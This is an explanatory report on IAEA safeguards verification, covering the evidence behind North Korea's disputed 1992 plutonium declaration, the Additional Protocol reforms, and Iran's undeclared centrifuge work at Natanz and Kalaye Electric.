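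The method assumes that the plutonium started with no americium. If the chemists left some behind, the sample will look older than it is. This might make 1990 plutonium look like 1989 plutonium, but not like 1991 plutonium.

The date is also reliable only if the two elements stayed together. North Korean workers had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could in theory have washed out more of one element than the other and shifted the date in either direction. The IAEA checked this by swiping nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistencies.

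A swipe can also pick up dust from more than one campaign, which gives an average date. Mixing can hide a campaign, but it can't produce a date outside the range of the real ones. Albright cautions that such results are "not incontrovertible", though he reports that the IAEA was confident there had been more campaigns than North Korea declared.

### Plutonium that did not match its waste

When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239. Some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Reprocessing does not change that share, because it separates elements by their chemistry and all plutonium isotopes behave alike chemically. If North Korea had processed one batch of fuel once, the finished plutonium and the traces in the waste should have contained the same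 share of plutonium-240.

The plutonium in the waste and the glove boxes differed in isotopic composition from the plutonium that North Korea presented. Perricos recalls Blix comparing the waste and the presented plutonium to two gloves that didn't fit. The mismatch implied that other fuel had gone through the plant.

The IAEA also used the isotopes to calculate the fuel's burn-up, the heat produced per tonne, which indicates how long the fuel had been in use. The result was higher than North Korea had claimed. Albright puts the plutonium in the samples at slightly more than 97.5% plutonium-239, which in this type of reactor corresponds to roughly 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne. Fuel with a higher burn-up contains more plutonium, so the higher figure also suggested that North Korea had separated more than it declared.

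### North Korea's explanations

North Korea denied everything and accused the IAEA of misunderstanding the evidence. It said the product and waste did not match because old waste from its 1975 work had become mixed with new waste. This might explain an odd reading from a waste tank, but it does not explain the glove boxes well. The 1975 work took place in a different laboratory, and North Korea only began building the Radiochemical Laboratory around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

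North Korea replied that the IAEA's burn-up analysis had ignored how unevenly the fuel burned. The objection was sound in principle, because fuel at the centre of such a core can reach several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge. North Korea also said that an asymmetrical arrangement of control rods had exaggerated the differences in the early years. Some American and IAEA officials thought this account, if true, could explain a few of the inconsistencies. But North Korea provided few operating records to support it, and uneven burning does not affect dates calculated from americium.

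Inspectors considered two ways the declaration might be false. North Korea might have reprocessed more of the research reactor's fuel than it had admitted, which would have added at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. Or it might have taken many more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor and separated several kilograms.

### Two buried waste sites

Reprocessing leaves highly radioactive waste, so a store of undeclared waste could show what else the plant had processed. In the autumn of 1992, member states began giving the IAEA information about two places at Yongbyon that North Korea appeared to have disguised. A US official said the camouflage work dated from shortly before inspections began.

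One site was outdoors, near the research reactor. Early satellite photographs showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of the waste stores that accompany Soviet research reactors. A Western official said it closely resembled one in Iraq. Later photographs showed the spot covered with earth and landscaping. North Korea had declared a different waste store nearby, which was new and had hardly been used.

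The other was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two storeys and later ones showed only one, because someone had banked earth around the lower floor. Trenches had once run between the building and the laboratory, perhaps for pipes.

In May, North Korea invited the IAEA to visit any site, whether or not it was in the initial report. In September, the agency asked to see two sites it had reason to connect with nuclear waste. Officials visited one on 11 September, and it turned out not to be nuclear. On 14 September they went inside the other, a building under military control that appeared to have only one storey. They had no equipment that could detect a hidden basement, and learned that there was one only after the visit.

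### The request for special inspections

The IAEA asked throughout the winter to inspect the building again. Blix raised the matter with the atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna, and sent senior officials to North Korea in January 1993. He told Choi that the agency was interested only in the space beneath the building's floor. North Korea withdrew its open invitation and refused the request.

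On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested special inspections. Under article 73 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers that the information the state has provided, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities under this Agreement" (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

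Under article 77, the IAEA and the state "shall consult forthwith", and the IAEA may then obtain access to additional information or places "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the Board or an arbitration panel can take up the dispute. But if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can use article 18 to call on the state to act without waiting for that process to finish.

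The test is therefore whether the information is adequate. The IAEA had only to show that the declaration and the samples could not both be right, and that North Korea's explanations had not resolved the conflict. It did not have to prove that hidden plutonium existed. But the two articles do not let inspectors force their way in. If a state refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council and take other measures under the IAEA's statute, such as suspending technical aid.

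The clause was standard in such agreements, but Perricos says that the IAEA had never before used it to demand access, because a request implied suspicion. In a closed session in late February, the secretariat showed the Board of Governors satellite photographs of the waste site taken before and after it was buried. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access to the information and the two sites was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

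On 10 March Choi replied that North Korea was in a "state of semi-war" because the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise, and that his government would put off considering an inspection team. Two days later North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix told Choi that the request still stood, because withdrawal takes three months and the safeguards agreement stays in force while a state is a party to the treaty. Choi answered that North Korea could not receive inspectors.

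On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its agreement, based on Blix's report that it was refusing access to the information, to the two sites and to inspectors generally. The Board also found, under article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. It did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium, which it had no means of establishing. The Board reported both findings to the UN Security Council, which on 11 May called on North Korea to comply. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal shortly before it would have taken effect.

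### The objection to foreign intelligence

North Korea refused the visits in January 1993, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. Its withdrawal statement of 12 March called that third party, the United States, a belligerent in an unfinished conflict and accused it of fabricating the information. It said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy and lead to demands to inspect one military base after another. North Korea also complained that the IAEA had ignored its request to inspect American nuclear weapons and bases in South Korea.

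Some of this was fair. The photographs did come from American satellites, and the United States had an interest in the result. If an inspection agency went wherever one government told it to look, other governments would soon stop trusting it, and a state at odds with that government could reasonably fear for its military secrets.

But the IAEA's case began with its own samples, not the photographs. It told North Korea in January that the sample results had raised doubts about the completeness of the initial report, and that it therefore could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. The samples gave the IAEA a reason to look further, and it used the intelligence to decide where. If the intelligence was false, a visit would have shown that, just as the visit of 11 September had cleared the other site. Blix offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors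 could still take samples. North Korea's refusal was what one would expect from a government hiding something in the basement, but it left the IAEA unable to find out whether the Americans were right.

### Grams or kilograms

The IAEA's team told North Korea in January 1993 that it could not exclude the existence of additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The samples could not narrow that range, because swipes collect specks of dust and the ratio of americium to plutonium is the same in a speck as in a kilogram. The isotopes indicated that each tonne of fuel had contained about 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium, but not how many tonnes the plant had dissolved. North Korea's account of a single reprocessing campaign could not be right, but the undeclared plutonium might still have amounted to very little.

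Estimating the plutonium in kilograms required a figure for the tonnes of fuel removed, which came from American intelligence. In December 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, disclosed that the reactor had shut down for 100 days in 1989, long enough for North Korea to remove some of its fuel. He thought this might have provided enough plutonium for one bomb, or one and a half at most. A US official later said the shutdown had lasted closer to 70 days.

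Albright estimated how much fuel North Korea could have changed in that time by comparing its reactor with Calder Hall, a British plant of similar design. With one unloading machine, emptying the core would have taken about 65 days, and refilling it between half as long and just as long again. In 70 days, then, North Korea could have replaced half to two-thirds of the core. With two machines it might have managed the whole core. Albright's calculation runs:

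**25 to 50 tonnes of fuel × about 0.285 kg per tonne ≈ 7 to 14 kg of plutonium**

**7 to 14 kg × 90% recovered ≈ 6 to 13 kg separated**

That would be enough for one weapon, or perhaps two. The concentration in this calculation comes from the IAEA's samples, but the tonnage depends on the length of the shutdown and a guess about machinery. The shutdown shows only that North Korea had an opportunity to remove the fuel. Albright gives the declared 100 grams as his lower bound and warns that published estimates may have been high because no one wanted to underestimate the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* put the total before 1994 at no more than 10 kg.

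### The refuelling of 1994

The reactor's fuel rods could have shown whether North Korea had replaced the core in 1989. Rods from the original load, which North Korea claimed was still in place, would have been in the reactor for eight years, and replacements for about five.

Average burn-up would not have been enough to show whether the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986 or only since 1989, because a reactor that runs well for five years can match one that runs badly for eight. Albright's middle estimate for this core, 600 megawatt-days per tonne, equals about 1,200 days at full power. The reactor would have had to run for about 40% of the time since 1986, or two-thirds of the time since 1989, and both are plausible. Inspectors therefore wanted a few hundred rods from particular positions. Burn-up varies so much across the core that a reading from a single rod means little unless its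 position is known.

In April 1994 North Korea announced that it would refuel the reactor. On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had already begun, without the safeguards the agency had requested. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not choose and set aside rods, and offered to let them sample the rods later from the cooling pond instead. The IAEA refused because nobody would then know which part of the core a rod had come from, and "future measurements would be meaningless".

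North Korea had said that unloading would take two months. But it used an additional machine that had arrived only a few weeks earlier without Western intelligence knowing, and according to an IAEA official the work continued around the clock. By 27 May it had removed nearly half the fuel. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed, and by the middle of the month almost all the fuel was in the pond. Inspectors were guarding the fuel, but the record of where each rod had been was lost.

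The haste looks like the destruction of evidence, and the Board concluded on 10 June that North Korea was preventing the IAEA from establishing the core's history. But this doesn't show that the core was a replacement. Even if the original fuel had never left the reactor, a government that wanted its enemies to wonder whether it had a bomb would have had a reason to spoil the test.

The Board also suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea withdrew from the IAEA. The United States began to seek sanctions. The crisis eased after Jimmy Carter, the former US president, visited Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for two modern reactors, and the IAEA would monitor the freeze. The framework postponed the question of past plutonium production until a significant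 part of the reactor project was complete. Over the following years, the IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea without settling any key issue. In 2000 it estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 report, but it was never able to start.

### Enrichment outside the freeze

The freeze applied to Yongbyon and to an unfinished reactor at Taechon. IAEA inspectors had no authority under the framework to search elsewhere, and Carlson notes that the framework's text did not address undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plants. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea publicly denied it. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and in 2003 it declared it was leaving the treaty. It tested a nuclear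 device in October 2006.

North Korea made a second declaration in June 2008, as part of a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. It reportedly put its separated plutonium at 37 kg, within outside estimates of 30 to 50 kg. Washington believed it had an agreement on how to verify this figure, but the agreement was verbal, and North Korea then said it had never accepted sampling at nuclear sites. In 1992 it had let inspectors wipe the glove boxes because it didn't know what they could learn from the samples, but by 2008 it did.

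The declaration covered plutonium production but not enrichment. North Korea acknowledged an enrichment programme in 2009, saying it was for reactor fuel, and in November 2010 it showed visiting American experts a finished centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. The IAEA had no part in the disclosure because North Korea had expelled its inspectors again in April 2009, and they have not returned since.

The IAEA now follows the programme through satellite images and published material. In its latest annual report, dated 28 August 2026, the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. Analysts found the plant by matching state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's June visit with satellite images of the building under construction.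 The agency also reported signs that a new annex to the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been operating since January.

The satellite images are an independent check, but the view inside came from photographs the government chose to release. Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l'AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d'enrichissement d'uranium à Yongbyon* reports that the IAEA could not determine how many of the cascades were complete or in use. On 18 November, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Board that North Korea had also finished the exterior of an extension to its original Yongbyon plant by late October, about six weeks after starting work on it (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

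VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification, estimated in June that the plants could together produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about 15 times the 25 kg that the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one bomb. This estimate of capacity depends on assumptions about machines that no inspector has examined.

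Grossi said in April that the arsenal probably numbered "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews (2026)). A March estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, cited in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, was about 60. North Korea also continues to make plutonium at Yongbyon. Analysts associate steam at the reprocessing plant with plutonium separation, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives a tentative estimate of four to six kilograms for the most recent campaign.

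## The powers inspectors gained after Iraq and North Korea

By the summer of 1992 the IAEA had caught two governments making false declarations within about a year. In response, its member states kept each government's own accounting records as the starting point and looked for more evidence to compare with them. They did not give inspectors everywhere the powers that the Security Council had imposed on defeated Iraq.

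### Decisions that needed no new treaty

In September 1991 the Board asked the director general, Hans Blix, to verify the correctness and completeness of South Africa's inventory, since South Africa had only just accepted comprehensive safeguards. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities was under safeguards.

The Board also changed when a state must report a new plant. Previously, the detailed arrangements that accompany each safeguards agreement normally required a state to submit the design at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. A government could therefore build an enrichment plant in secret and tell the IAEA six months before starting it up without breaking any rule. Iraq may not yet have been required to report its plant at Sharqat, which had buildings but no separators in 1991.

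Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it or authorise its construction, and to send more detail as the design develops. This rule is called modified Code 3.1. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues rank the change as the most important of the early reforms.

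Modified Code 3.1 is still a reporting rule, so a dishonest government can ignore it. But if someone else finds an unreported enrichment plant under construction, the government can no longer reply that its report isn't due yet, and the IAEA doesn't have to show that any uranium has arrived. The rule binds only states that have accepted it, and Iran later went back to the old version.

Inspectors need outside information to find the construction site. Blix told the Board in December 1991 that they could not search a whole country, and that if a state hid something, someone else would have to tell them where to look. He wanted the IAEA to use press reports and other governments' intelligence after examining them critically. He accepted that governments might supply information for their own ends, but thought refusing it would be a worse mistake.

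### Programme 93+2

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a larger review, called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to finish in two years. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the secretariat sorted the resulting proposals by legal basis. The secretariat judged that it could already require early design information, use satellite images and take environmental samples where inspectors had access. In June 1995 the Board took note of its plan to use these measures. Other measures needed a new legal instrument, which a committee open to all member states negotiated between July 1996 and April 1997. The Board approved the text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

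Some governments mainly wanted stronger inspections, while others worried about the cost to their industries. Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement to American leadership and to the five nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Iraq could not influence the talks because it had lost the war.

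The compromise left gaps. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The Protocol requires regular reports of exports only, with no systematic verification. Its lists also leave out equipment for making the weapon itself and dual-use goods, such as machine tools that both enrichment plants and car factories might buy.

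### A longer declaration, and more ways to test it

A state with a Protocol in force must declare far more than its nuclear material. It must describe its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It must also provide information on every building on a nuclear site and on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material (IAEA, 2013). Under such rules, Iraq would have had to declare its yellowcake plant at Al Qaim and all the buildings at Tuwaitha.

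The longer declaration gives others more specific claims to check, though a government willing to lie about its uranium can also lie about its buildings. If a government declares a building as a warehouse, it has to keep that claim consistent with the building's power supply, its ventilation and the dust on its floor.

Inspectors can test such claims through complementary access, the Protocol's term for visits beyond ordinary inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the IAEA may request a visit to check that a place holds nothing undeclared, or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. It must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but the minimum is two hours for certain inspections at declared facilities, and less in exceptional circumstances. Under these rules,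 an inspector at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door the same day. The government can still refuse entry, but it no longer chooses the building or has weeks to empty it.

Trade reports come from governments that may have no reason to protect the buyer. When one country reports selling enrichment equipment to another, the IAEA can ask the buyer to confirm the purchase and check whether the machines appear in the buyer's declaration. To hide the import, the buyer must smuggle the equipment or persuade the seller's government not to report the sale. It could also assemble a plant from pumps and power supplies that governments don't have to report.

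The IAEA can obtain satellite images without the state's cooperation. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025. The agency can choose pictures from a supplier's catalogue and also uses radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Commercial images weaken North Korea's 1993 objection that the pictures came from an enemy. But they show only the outside of a building, so an enrichment plant designed to look like an ordinary factory can remain undetected unless something else draws attention to it.

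### How a speck of dust can contradict a declaration

Environmental sampling can show what went on inside a facility. Modern enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, a gas at low pressure. When workers connect a cylinder or open a pipe, a tiny amount escapes and reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles of uranyl fluoride. These are typically about a thousandth of a millimetre across or smaller. They settle on ledges, floors and machinery, and cleaning rarely removes them all. Each particle has the same mix of uranium isotopes as the gas it formed from.

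An inspector in clean gloves wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. At the laboratory, analysts transfer the dust to a small disc and search it for uranium. In one common method, they fire a beam of ions at the particles, which knocks uranium atoms loose and gives some of them an electric charge. A magnet then sorts the charged atoms by mass, as Iraq's separators at Tarmiya did on a much larger scale, and detectors count the atoms of each isotope.

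The advantage is that analysts can measure each particle separately. Suppose a plant declares that it has never enriched uranium above 5%, and a cloth picks up 10,000 particles of equal size. Of these, 9,990 contain uranium enriched to 4%, and ten contain uranium enriched to 60%. If the laboratory dissolved the whole sample and took one reading, it would get

**(9,990 × 4% + 10 × 60%) / 10,000 ≈ 4.06%**

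which is consistent with the declaration. A particle-by-particle analysis finds ten specks at 60%, and the state then has to explain them.

The particles prove that uranium enriched to 60% reached the room, but not that the plant produced it. There may be an innocent explanation. The plant may have bought second-hand machines from a country that had used them to enrich uranium further, or a visitor may have brought the dust in on clothing. A plant can also briefly overshoot its intended enrichment while starting up. Other isotopes help narrow the possibilities. Uranium-236, for example, forms in reactors, so its presence means some of the uranium has been through one. If the state blames a foreign supplier, the IAEA can ask for samples from that supplier's equipment and compare them.

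Dating the uranium would help test the second-hand explanation, but uranium is much harder to date than the plutonium from Yongbyon. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years, compared with 14 years for the plutonium isotope that inspectors used in North Korea. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across holds roughly six billion uranium atoms. Over ten years, a particle that size would produce only about 60 atoms of thorium-230 if it were ordinary reactor-grade uranium, and closer to 2,000 if it were highly enriched uranium, which contains far more uranium-234. The IAEA's laboratory and others in its network were still developing this kind of dating in 2025.

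The IAEA uses 26 qualified outside laboratories to analyze its nuclear and environmental samples. They include laboratories in China, Russia, the United States and Europe, which makes it harder for a state to dismiss an unwelcome result as a rival's fabrication.

Under the older agreements, inspectors take swipe samples during visits they are entitled to make. The Protocol lets them do so at any location the IAEA specifies. If a state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA nearby or by other means. The Protocol also allows sampling of air, water or soil across a wide area to look for unknown nuclear plants, but only once the Board has approved the technique.

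### Judging the state as a whole

For many years the IAEA planned its inspections by type of facility. A reactor of a given kind received a set number of visits whatever country it was in, and inspectors evaluated each site's results separately. After Iraq, the agency moved to what it now calls the State-level approach, in which a team of analysts evaluates everything known about a country as a whole.

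Suppose a country has one reactor and declares no work on reprocessing. Its chemists begin publishing papers on separating plutonium, and satellite images show a new building with unusually thick walls at their institute. Neither breaks a rule, and an inspector counting fuel at the reactor would miss both. But inspectors could treat them as reasons to request a visit to the institute and take swipe samples.

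The team begins with an "acquisition path analysis", which identifies every technically plausible way for the country to obtain material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. The one-reactor state, for example, could divert used fuel and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant. The IAEA sorts paths into those that take up to two years, two to five years, and longer. It then sets targets for detecting the steps on each path, putting the most effort into short paths and sensitive material. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model hidden plant, with standard processing times, so that different teams would reach comparable results.

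As of June 2022, the IAEA had approved individual safeguards approaches for 133 states with comprehensive agreements, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament site. By mid-2025 it had applied its latest method to 45 of the most transparent states.

The method also saves money. Where the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared programme, it can inspect the declared plants less often. Its 2025 paper found that the number of field visits would stay the same or fall for almost all the states covered by the latest method. This is sensible if the conclusion is right, but if the agency has missed a hidden plant, the mistake also reduces the inspections that might catch material being moved there.

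### Two conclusions, and how many states receive each

The IAEA reports one of two main findings for a state with a comprehensive agreement. The narrower is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, meaning the agency found no sign that anyone had removed material from the declared stock. The "broader conclusion" is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which also requires the agency to have found no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol in force, and only after an evaluation that can take years.

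The word "indication" limits the broader conclusion to a report that the IAEA looked, with adequate tools, and found nothing. Blix acknowledged in the 1990s that no system could give absolute assurance. The narrower finding would still be true if a state had a hidden workshop like the one in the fuel-factory example.

In 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had Additional Protocols, according to IAEA figures reported by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

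| Position at the end of 2025 | States | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Protocol in force, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| No Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Original small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
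| Iran | 1 | None for material previously declared at several facilities |

The IAEA therefore gave assurance about undeclared material for 75 of the 182 states, about two-fifths and the same number as in 2024. A state can lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), issued by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the IAEA again could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency had found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

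### Did the older agreements already cover completeness?

A few states, including Iran, have argued that a comprehensive agreement lets the IAEA verify only what a state has declared, and that looking for anything else requires an Additional Protocol. The IAEA says it always had the authority to look beyond declarations but lacked the tools.

Its case starts with the word "all" in paragraph 2 of the model agreement. Governments drafting the text rejected a proposal to limit safeguards to material that the state had reported. The Board's power to act under paragraph 19 extends to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material a state should have declared but did not. Special inspections can also go beyond the places open to routine ones, which would make little sense if the agreement covered only declared material.

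The Board also acted on this reading. It found Iraq in non-compliance for failing to declare material and in 1993 called for access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, years before the Protocol existed. In March 1995 it reiterated that the system should verify both correctness and completeness.

Opponents point out that under paragraph 2, safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and that those terms mostly concern records, agreed strategic points and declared facilities. The IAEA itself worked that way for twenty years. They add that several of the Board's decisions concerned individual countries or took the form of a chairman's summary, and that the Board cannot broaden a treaty after a state has signed it on narrower terms. They also ask why, if the authority already existed, governments spent a year negotiating a Protocol that each state remains free to refuse.

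The text and the drafting history favour the IAEA. It is hard to see why governments would promise to place all their material under safeguards if they could escape the promise by not declaring some of it. The agency's neglect of this power in its early practice does not mean it lacked the power. On the Protocol, the IAEA answers that a right to verify completeness is of limited use when the main tool is a special inspection. It says it must justify each one individually, and that states treat them as accusations.

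The critics have a point about results. The IAEA looks for signs of undeclared activity in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but it declines to report that there is none unless the state also has a Protocol. The legal dispute matters most when a clue turns up in such a state without a Protocol. On the IAEA's reading, it can demand an explanation and, if necessary, a special inspection, but on the narrower reading the government could reply that the matter was outside the agency's authority.

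### Discretion and foreign intelligence

The State-level approach revived the argument in a different form. Inspecting by type of facility was crude, but every government could see that the same reactor received the same treatment everywhere. Under the new approach, analysts weigh a whole country's circumstances, so two countries with similar reactors may be treated differently. Russia and several other states worried that the secretariat would present political choices as technical ones and rely on intelligence from governments hostile to the inspected state. In 2012 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, asked the director general to explain the approach.

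His 2013 paper said that the analysis of paths to a bomb involves no judgement about whether a state intends to take one. The IAEA may consider differences between states in their fuel cycle, the quality of their accounting system and their record of cooperation, but not "political or other extraneous considerations". It later standardised the method further and consulted 25 members of the Board. These steps limit discretion in deciding how many inspections a country should have, but they help less in deciding whether to believe a document from an intelligence service.

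The IAEA's judgement of a document can go against the government that supplied it. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that papers it had received from the United States, describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic. It could tell partly because it could check names and dates against other records. Intelligence is harder to test when the supplier will not let the accused state see it, because the state then cannot point out errors. The IAEA has to protect its sources or lose them, so it cannot fully solve this problem. Physical evidence helps more, as in September 1992, when a visit cleared one of the suspected sites in North Korea.

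### What a government can still refuse

No state has to accept an Additional Protocol, and a government planning to cheat has the most reason to refuse. As of June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought a Protocol into force. In 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues listed Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico as the only non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty that had more than one nuclear facility and no Protocol. Mexico has since adopted one. States continue to join, and the EU noted in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had done so that year.

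A state that has accepted a Protocol can still refuse inspectors entry. It may also restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive technology, though it is supposed to offer them another way to settle the question. If it refuses outright, the IAEA can only take the matter to its Board, which can refer it to the Security Council, as happened with North Korea.

The same is true of the older agreements, even when they legally bind the state. The EU maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", but the agency stopped all its verification work on the ground in Iran in February (IAEA, 2026).

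## Iran: undeclared enrichment sites and the limits of its own regulator

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). It follows the model text. Iran has since failed to report several things, including imported uranium, a centrifuge workshop and a pilot uranium-processing plant. Usually someone outside the government, such as an exile group or a foreign intelligence service, drew attention to the omission first.

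### A regulator inside the operator

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), founded in 1973, runs the country's civilian nuclear programme. The IAEA's country profile, *Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes it as responsible for all work on nuclear technology. It is a government body outside the energy ministry, and its head, Mohammad Eslami, is also a vice-president of Iran. *Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI)*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative that is no longer updated, lists five divisions, including one for power plants, one for nuclear fuel production and the nuclear regulator. Under that structure, the regulator reports to the same head as the plants it supervises.

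An IAEA team reviewed Iran's nuclear regulator in 2010. Such reviews examine a country's laws and institutions for nuclear safety (IAEA 2010), but they do not test whether its safeguards declarations are true.

Iran's accounting reports to the IAEA are confidential, so outsiders can't see who signs them. The published correspondence comes from the AEOI and from Iran's diplomatic mission in Vienna. The AEOI and the IAEA issued a joint statement in March 2023 about uranium traces at undeclared sites. In June 2025 the mission sent Iran's reply to a critical report on the same subject, and the IAEA circulated the reply as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

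Since mid-2025 the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, has controlled what the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) and the country's nuclear regulator may report. Eslami, the AEOI's head, said that October that the Council would use AEOI reports to judge whether dealings with the IAEA complied with Iranian law (Eghtesad Online's *Interaction with IAEA in Conformity with Iran's Parliamentary Law* (2025)). In November Iran told the IAEA that "any cooperation" depended on the Council's decision, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). An AEOI accountant would therefore need the Council's permission to report the state of a bombed plant.

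It is unclear how much the regulator's staff knew about hidden work. The AEOI itself ran the secret centrifuge work of the 1990s, so a regulator who found out would have had to report it to the people responsible. Military work was even further from the regulator's reach. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. According to a 2007 US intelligence estimate, "military entities" were developing weapons under government direction until autumn 2003. That work could stay out of the accounts without anyone in the AEOI's regulatory division lying, as with the hidden workshop in the fuel-factory example.

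### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, said at a press conference that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities, including one near the town of Natanz. Some of its claims proved accurate. American officials already knew about at least some of the activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). When IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, they found a pilot enrichment plant with centrifuges in place and underground halls designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

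Building Natanz in secret did not clearly break the rules. The old version of Code 3.1 still applied to Iran, and under it Iran did not yet have to submit the plant's design to the IAEA because no uranium had arrived. Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003.

The inspectors questioned whether Iran had tested its centrifuges with uranium. Iran said it had developed them from open literature, computer models and tests without uranium. But engineers normally test such machines on uranium hexafluoride gas before building a plant for thousands of them. If Iran had done so, it had used unreported uranium.

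Inspectors took swipe samples at the pilot plant before Iran put any uranium into it, and laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, which contradicted its earlier claim that the programme was home-grown.

### Kalaye Electric

The exile group had also named Kalaye Electric, an AEOI company with a workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied testing any with uranium. It refused to let inspectors take samples that June but agreed in August. By then the premises had been refurbished, which the inspectors noticed. Their samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared inventory.

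The particles made a small accounting discrepancy more suspicious. Iran had imported natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, including about 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride. When it showed inspectors this material in 2003, 1.9 kg of the gas was missing, a loss of about 0.2% that could easily have been an accident. Iran blamed leaking valves. In October, after the IAEA's Board had demanded answers, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002, and had enriched a small amount of uranium in the process.

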